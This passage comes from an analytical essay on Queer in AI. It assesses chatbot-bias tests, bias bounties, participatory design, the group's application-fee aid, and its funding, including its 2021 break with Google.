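The coding rule was much looser than this suggests. A response counted if it contained at least one legal or medical term, so a single mention of Britain's National Health Service could be enough. Many of the questions were about healthcare or policy and would be hard to answer without such terms. Jamie Wareham, who writes the QueerAF newsletter, had invited its readers to shape the investigation, and the questions came from their concerns. That is a sensible way to find out what readers care about, but the questions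 aren't a sample of what people usually ask chatbots.

The figure supports the claim that these chatbots use legal or medical vocabulary in nearly all their answers to this set of questions. It doesn't distinguish an answer that treats being trans as a disorder from one that mentions a court ruling in passing. A better test would use only questions about history or personal experience, code the main framing of each answer, and compare the results with answers to similar questions about another group.

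Turner also argues that an answer can cite real reports and rulings and still leave out what trans people know about their own lives, an omission that counting terms can't detect.

### The 2021 risk-management submission

Queer in AI had proposed its own remedies in 2021, in *Rebuilding Trust*. Ashwin and colleagues want developers to publish standard descriptions of their datasets and models so that independent groups can inspect them, and they want those groups to have funding that doesn't come from the companies they monitor. They also ask for funding for affinity groups like their own, so they stand to benefit from this proposal.

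The second proposal is participatory design, in which queer people help decide what to build rather than only test a finished product. Developers would pay them and tell them how the system might use their data. The paper warns against "participation washing", in which a company presents token or exploitative involvement as genuine participation.

The submission treats privacy as the basic requirement. It says people should choose whether to provide data and be able to change or delete it, and developers should leave out gender unless users have agreed to its use for a specific purpose. It also suggests flooding databases with false profiles to hide the real ones. False profiles might protect people from a hostile company, but they would also spoil the data that outside monitors need.

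The submission rejects any attempt to detect sexuality or gender identity automatically, even if queer people help design the system. It also proposes a "queer epistemology", an approach to knowledge that draws on queer, trans, feminist and postcolonial theory. This proposal is the vaguest part of the submission, and is mostly a plan for interviews and theoretical work that might later produce tools for designers.

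The policy options are more conventional. Companies would disclose when they use algorithms to make decisions, explain individual decisions, assess risks in advance and audit the results, with stricter rules where more is at stake. New privacy laws shouldn't weaken people's right to sue for discrimination. These measures would help, but an audit of the 1,000 job applicants would still miss the 14-point gap unless the auditor could work around the missing data.

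### Bias bounties

In a bias bounty, a company invites the public to look for biased or harmful results from one of its systems. It scores the submissions against its own rubric and may award prizes. Twitter ran one in 2021 for its image-cropping software. Some Queer in AI organizers took part and were disappointed that the rubric missed common harms to queer people.

In *Bound by the Bounty* (2023), another paper in the organization's name, Dennler, Ovalle and colleagues describe a workshop they held at FAccT in 2022 to redesign the process. Nine teams of about three to five people, six in person and three online, took part in three-hour sessions. All participants had registered for the conference, so they had technical knowledge and the means to attend. The organizers didn't record how many of them were queer.

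Seven teams criticized systems that force people into fixed categories or don't let them change how they identify. Six worried about the risks of taking part. Someone who reports a harm may out themselves to the company, and looking for harms exposes them to abusive material. Participants also pointed out that a rubric based on the number of people affected would give low scores to harms to small groups.

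Participants wanted anonymous reporting, safety guides for people without a technical background, and a say before a company builds a system. Some also wanted affected communities to run the bounties and be able to veto a system. One team suggested that local youth centers look after the data while technology companies supply only the tools.

Dennler and colleagues conclude that bounties can't be effective unless communities own them. Only two of the nine teams discussed ownership, though this may understate the support for it. The quoted remarks on ownership all come from online teams, which started from existing ways of scoring harms. The in-person teams chose to start from the harms of a particular AI system.

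The conclusion still seems too strong. A company that runs a bounty for selfish reasons can still fix a real fault that someone finds, and one online team praised bounties for opening up the search for bias. The paper acknowledges that community ownership also has practical problems. Communities have less money than companies, grant-makers may have their own goals, and a company can try to block outsiders from probing its system.

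### Repair or refusal

Better measurement and debiasing could arguably fix most of these harms. Developers can, for example, add pronouns to a model's vocabulary or write filters that take context into account. But measuring a harm to a group requires data on who belongs to it. Tomasev and colleagues describe a medical system that identifies patients who might benefit from drugs that prevent HIV infection. In validation, it flagged 46.4% of the men who later contracted HIV and none of the women. The researchers could see this failure because they had data on sex, but they would have missed a similar failure for trans patients if the records didn't show who was trans.

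One workshop team said that the right response to a developer is often "you should not be doing this". This objection is convincing for a system that detects sexuality from faces, because a more accurate system would be more useful to a government that persecutes gay people.

Queer in AI's submission rests partly on a different claim, that sexuality is inherently undetectable. This argument is riskier, because an accurate system would disprove it and strengthen the argument from harm. Tomasev and colleagues also reject the existing systems, but they think accurate prediction is plausible in the near future, especially from people's online behavior.

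The case for refusing to build a system is weaker in hiring. Tomasev and colleagues cite research in which human graders gave lower scores to résumés with items associated with queerness. Rejecting the software would leave such graders in charge. Another workshop team similarly argued that a ban on hiring algorithms assumes nobody can improve on the status quo. Whether to build such a system depends on how it compares with the people it would replace, and making that comparison for queer applicants again requires data that few employers have.

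### Workshop research in 2025 and 2026

The papers in the 2025 workshop volume cover a wider range of subjects. One examines how language models respond to LGBTQ+ language, and another looks at the dehumanization of LGBTQ+ groups in sexual interactions with ChatGPT. Inclusion in the workshop doesn't make a paper's findings Queer in AI's position.

In June 2026, members helped organize *Common Ground*, a session of just over two hours at FAccT in Montreal. It was about how queer communities experience and respond to harm from algorithms, and how their responses could inform the way institutions govern AI. Participants were to work in small groups, in person or online, through scenarios about recommendations, content moderation and access to services.

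The *Common Ground* organizers were interested in algorithmic collective action, in which people coordinate their behavior to change what an algorithm does. Queer people already use informal tactics of this sort. For example, participants in the 2022 bounty workshop described writing "le$bian" to get past moderation software. The organizers planned to collect such tactics in a public repository, along with the reasons people find them hard to use, and to write a position paper with the *Common Ground* participants.

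## The 2023 case study of community-led participation

Queer in AI's organizers published a case study of their programs in 2023, and it won a best paper award at FAccT, according to the University of Colorado Boulder. The organizers also use the programs to make a broader argument about participatory design. They think people affected by AI need lasting organizations of their own, because the participation companies offer is usually too brief and narrow to change much.

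### The argument

Ovalle and colleagues begin with a popular remedy for harmful AI systems, which is to involve the people they affect in the design. They support the idea, citing Birhane and colleagues' *Power to the People?* (2022) among their sources for the hope that it can shift power toward marginalized groups. But they object to how companies do it. A company usually invites people for a narrow task and a short time, so participants can comment on a product but probably can't stop it.

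The organizers also criticize "participation washing", citing Sloane and colleagues' *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2022). They mention the Kenyan workers who, without adequate mental health support, had to read descriptions of sexual abuse and violence to make ChatGPT less toxic. This isn't a very good example of participation washing, because the work was ordinary contract labor and nobody needed to present it as community involvement. EMNLP's request that Queer in AI approve its safety measures in Abu Dhabi is a better example.

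Ovalle and colleagues also question whether marginalized communities should work at all with companies that put profit ahead of those communities' safety. They want a "culture of participation", in which people take part in AI research and institutions for years and the community holds the power. They cite Queer in AI as evidence that a community can run an organization this way. They conclude that AI ethicists who value participation should work with groups like Queer in AI and study how these groups operate, including their administrative work.

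Both of the 2022 papers the case study cites are mainly about how to involve people in building AI systems. The case study focuses on an organization that exists whether or not anyone is building a system. It is good evidence that volunteers can keep such an organization going for five years, but weaker evidence that company-run participation fails, because the organizers rely on other people's research and don't examine any company-run project in detail. In principle, a company could also give a community a permanent role and a veto, which would address much of the organizers' complaint.

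### The principles in practice

Decentralization, one of the group's three principles, makes it easy for someone with a complaint to start a program. The conference guide began when members discussed registration forms in a public Slack channel, and the work on deadnaming began the same way.

Intersectionality affects which problems Queer in AI takes on. For example, the group provides live captions at its events and held a discussion of queerness, caste and AI at NeurIPS in 2021. However, Ovalle and colleagues acknowledge that its organizers lack diversity in ethnicity, place of origin, caste, disability and gender identity.

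Community leadership is a matter of degree, and the organizers place research on a scale:

- **Community-informed:** researchers ask people to draw on their own experience to guide the questions, the data collection or the interpretation.
- **Community-involved:** people from the community also help plan the research and make decisions.
- **Community-led:** researchers and community members share the decisions at every stage, from the design of the study to any policy that comes out of it. The distinction between researcher and participant disappears, and the research is meant to lead to action as well as knowledge.

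By this standard, QueerAF's 2026 test of chatbots was community-informed, because readers' concerns shaped the questions. The case study is community-led. The scale describes who makes the decisions, not how good the evidence is, so a community-led survey can still reach an unrepresentative sample.

### Help with application fees

The best-documented program helps people pay for graduate school applications. An application in North America or parts of Europe costs about $50 to $150. Applicants may also have to pay for the GRE (a standardized admissions test), an English test, transcripts and translations, so one round of applications can easily cost more than $1,000. Ovalle and colleagues cite Black in AI's figure that the GRE costs three times the average monthly salary in Ethiopia. Some queer applicants have also lost their family's financial support or pay for gender-affirming care themselves.

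| Academic year | Maximum per person | Recipients | Total paid | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | $750 | 31 | $16,689 | $538 |
| 2021–22 | $1,250 | 81 | $70,607 | $872 |
| 2022–23 (incomplete) | $1,250 | 48 | $40,476 | $843 |

Over the three cycles, the program paid $127,772 to 160 people, or about $800 each. In its *Graduate School Application Programs*, Queer in AI offered the money to queer people applying to graduate programs in medicine or any STEM field, not only AI. It also offered to match applicants with mentors who would comment on their application materials.

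Applicants don't have to prove that they need the money, because the organizers don't want to decide who is "deserving" and because proof can be difficult or risky to provide. In a feedback survey of recipients, 67% mentioned a lack of fee waivers at universities, 14% had been unable to produce the right documents for one, and 10% feared outing themselves. For example, a student whose parents cut them off for being gay may still appear to have enough family income, and would have to come out to an admissions office to explain why none of it is available.

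The drawback is that the money may go to whoever applies first. The 2021 round closed early because the money ran out, so a student who heard about it late would have received nothing, however poor they were. The group's page also mentions reimbursements, which suggests some recipients had to pay the fees up front.

The next year's form on record, oSTEM and Queer in AI's *2023 oSTEM/Queer in AI Grad App Scholarship Application* (2023), set two deadlines, with a review about a week after each, which gives late applicants a better chance. The maximum award fell back to $750, which would let the same budget reach more people.

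The feedback suggests that the aid helped recipients. Of the 46 who responded, out of 160, 56% said it allowed them to take admissions tests, and 40% said it kept them from skipping groceries or bills. Most could apply to more programs, around six more on average. Those whom the aid helped most may have been more likely to respond, but even if nobody else benefited in this way, about 18 people didn't have to skip groceries or bills. The organizers don't report how many recipients got into a program.

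The organizers are also uneasy that much of the money goes to rich universities and testing companies whose fees keep people out. They decided that applicants need help now, even if providing it reinforces the system. This seems right, because a boycott by a few dozen applicants would barely affect the universities but could keep those applicants from having a career. The organizers also point to the ELLIS PhD Program, a European doctoral scheme that requires neither fees nor standardized tests. Advocates have used the group's survey data to argue that other departments should drop both.

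### Hierarchy, access and burnout

Ovalle and colleagues discuss three problems that they expect any community-led AI organization to face: hierarchy, accessibility and funding.

Differences in power remained after Queer in AI dropped its president. Core organizers know how things work and have more say over the group's direction. Newer members, especially those who aren't used to navigating loose social networks, may find it hard to see how core organizers reach decisions. A president would at least be easy to identify and replace. The organizers also don't mention a term limit for unpaid core organizers, who may have as much influence as the paid administrators.

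Access is a problem partly because the work is unpaid. Volunteers need free time, a computer and an internet connection, and every activity requires English. Meeting times suit Europe and America but are inconvenient for much of Asia. Most events accompany conferences that researchers from richer countries attend, and the group has few links with queer networks in the Global South.

Translation and better meeting times would solve only part of this. Organizers from Turkey, Colombia and India explained that much queer activism in their countries is about survival and basic rights. Being openly queer in science can seem a luxury by comparison, and it can be dangerous where the law punishes homosexuality.

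The work also exhausts the people who do it. Past organizers described fatigue and anxiety, and some fell behind on their own schedules. Ovalle and colleagues partly blame the group's loose structure, in which people choose their own tasks and coordinate among themselves. Newcomers and neurodivergent members can find this hard to follow. The group decentralized partly to spread the work over more people, but decentralization may also add to the strain.

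"Queer in AI: A Case Study in Community-Led Participatory AI" argues that no single group can include everyone, and that researchers who want broad participation should work with several groups that have different structures. This is reasonable, but it limits how far others can use Queer in AI as a model, because an organization that suits English-speaking graduate students may not suit the people whom AI systems harm most.

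### Where the money comes from

Queer in AI spent $100,658 in 2022. The largest items were fee aid ($40,435), two administrative contractors ($33,220) and speakers' fees ($14,500). It also gave out $5,000 in emergency grants to queer people. The itemized expenses add up to about $108,000, so at least one figure in the accounts is probably wrong.

| New income | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate sponsors | $97,500 | $78,000 |
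| oSTEM (parent organization) | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| Donations | $33,288 | $13,711 |
| Grants | $0 | $5,000 |
| Total | $150,788 | $106,711 |

Corporate sponsors supplied about 73% of Queer in AI's new income in 2022, up from 65% the year before. In return, they get recruiting booths, short speaking slots and the résumés of members who agree to share them. Donations fell by more than half in 2022, although Ovalle and colleagues write that the group "has been growing donations".

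This dependence is hard to reconcile with an argument for shifting power away from corporations. The organizers admit that it may cast doubt on their independence, and they consider some of the large technology companies that fund them complicit in oppression. They also say grants are hard to get, partly because many science funders' diversity programs have the same gap as the NSF's.

The group did carry $174,021 over from 2021, enough for more than a year and a half of spending at the 2022 rate, which makes it easier to turn down a sponsor. It's less clear why the fee program ran out of budget in the 2021–22 season when the group had so much left over. The organizers may have been saving for later rounds or guarding against the loss of a sponsor, but they don't explain this.

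Sending money is difficult too. For security reasons, oSTEM allows only one Queer in AI organizer to make PayPal payments, and oSTEM's chief executive has to make every wire transfer and card payment. PayPal works poorly in China, India and many African countries, and payments often set off false fraud alerts. These problems particularly affect the fee program, because 19 of the 46 recipients who gave feedback were in Asia.

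### The break with Google

In May 2021, Queer in AI gave up Google, one of its largest sponsors, over the company's treatment of three employees. Two of them, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, had co-led Google's Ethical AI team. Gebru left in December 2020 after a conflict over a paper on the dangers of large language models. She says Google fired her. According to Fortune (2020), Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff that she had offered to resign and the company had accepted.

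Google fired Mitchell three months later, reportedly for using automated scripts to find emails showing mistreatment of Gebru (The Next Web, *AI diversity groups snub future funding from Google over staff treatment*, 2021). The third employee, recruiter April Christina Curley, says Google fired her for calling out racism at the company.

On 10 May, Black in AI, Queer in AI, and Widening NLP (2021) announced in a joint statement that they were ending their sponsorship relationship with Google. They said they couldn't reconcile its actions with their missions until it addressed the harm it had done. They urged the company to allow research critical of its products and invited its leaders to a meeting. None of the three groups had rejected a corporate sponsor before, according to The Next Web.

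Ovalle and colleagues put the cost to Queer in AI at $20,000 a year and write that the group has turned down or dropped many other sponsors on ethical grounds. The Google decision is the best evidence that sponsors don't control the group. Sponsors could still influence it in less visible ways, such as by making it reluctant to criticize a company paying for the next workshop, and the published accounts can't rule that out.

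The accounts also list $20,000 in both 2021 and 2022 from DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. The joint statement mentions Google, and once Google Research, but not DeepMind or Alphabet, so the payments don't contradict its wording. Neither the statement nor the case study explains how the organizers viewed DeepMind. The 2021 payment may also have come before the break.

NeurIPS lists a panel called *Google Talk* (2025) at an event that Queer in AI shared with Women in ML and LatinX in AI. Any of the three groups could have arranged the panel, so the listing doesn't show that Queer in AI has accepted Google's money again.

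### Funding after the case study

In October 2023, the Ford Foundation approved a $50,000 grant to oSTEM for Queer in AI's core work, including research on inequities in AI development. The grant ran from January 2024 to December 2025 and averaged $25,000 a year, more than the Google funding Queer in AI gave up and five times the group's grant income in 2022.

Queer in AI still had sponsors in 2024, when the program for its NeurIPS workshop included half an hour at a sponsor booth between two working sessions on participatory AI and data governance. The program doesn't list the sponsors, so it's unclear whether the losses that organizers reported in 2026 had already begun.

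Tax filings don't clearly show later spending because Queer in AI's money passes through oSTEM. Impala's summary of oSTEM's filing for the year to June 2024, *Out in Science Technology Engineering & Mathematics Inc oSTEM*, lists $5,700 for Queer in AI's NeurIPS workshops. It also lists $131,600 for oSTEM chapters and individuals, including an unspecified amount for help with graduate application fees. Both figures are probably expenses.

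oSTEM had financial trouble of its own around the time of the case study. It spent $341,465 more than it took in during the year to June 2023, according to ProPublica's *Out In Science Technology Engineering & Mathematics Incorpor*, though it still had net assets of $951,573.

### Objections

In the case study, the organizers assess their own work, which is an obvious weakness. Because the author list is so inclusive, few people with inside knowledge were left to judge the group independently. Katta Spiel and Os Keyes, two scholars who aren't on the list, commented on earlier drafts.

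Because the organizers were writing about their own group, they also had access to accounts and private survey responses that an outsider might never have seen. They disclose some unflattering results, such as the modest adoption of their conference guide. But they chose what to measure, and readers can't check most of the results.

The case study has no comparison group either. Some recipients of fee aid might have found the money elsewhere, and the feedback survey can't show how many. If the aid program had more applicants than money, it could choose recipients by lottery and later ask all applicants how many programs they applied to and whether they got in. This would provide better evidence without requiring proof of need. A lottery might also be fairer than first come, first served, although the group would have to keep contact details that could out people.

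A deeper objection is that most of the group's programs change institutions rather than AI systems. A better registration form, for example, doesn't make a chatbot less biased. Some of the other community groups that Ovalle and colleagues mention work on the technology more directly, such as Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster that has helped develop software that labels parts of speech in te reo Māori.

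The organizers reply that a culture of participation has to come first. People can't shape AI research if they can't afford to enter the field or if its conferences drive them away. The organizers draw a parallel with medicine. The American Psychiatric Association classified homosexuality as a mental illness until 1973, and the medical profession was fatally slow to respond to HIV/AIDS until activists pressured it. They suggest that a profession with more queer people in positions of influence might have saved many lives.

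These examples support only part of the reply. In both cases, the organizers credit activists with the change, which is a good argument for organized communities but a weaker one for helping more queer people join the profession, which is what fee aid and socials mostly do.

Some of the group's members have gone on to do research that could improve AI systems, such as the studies of text filters and pronouns, but Ovalle and colleagues don't trace this work to the group's programs. To test their reply, someone would have to follow people who entered AI with the group's help and see whether their work changed any systems. The first recipients of fee aid applied in 2020–21, so those who went straight into a five-year doctorate would not have finished until 2026.
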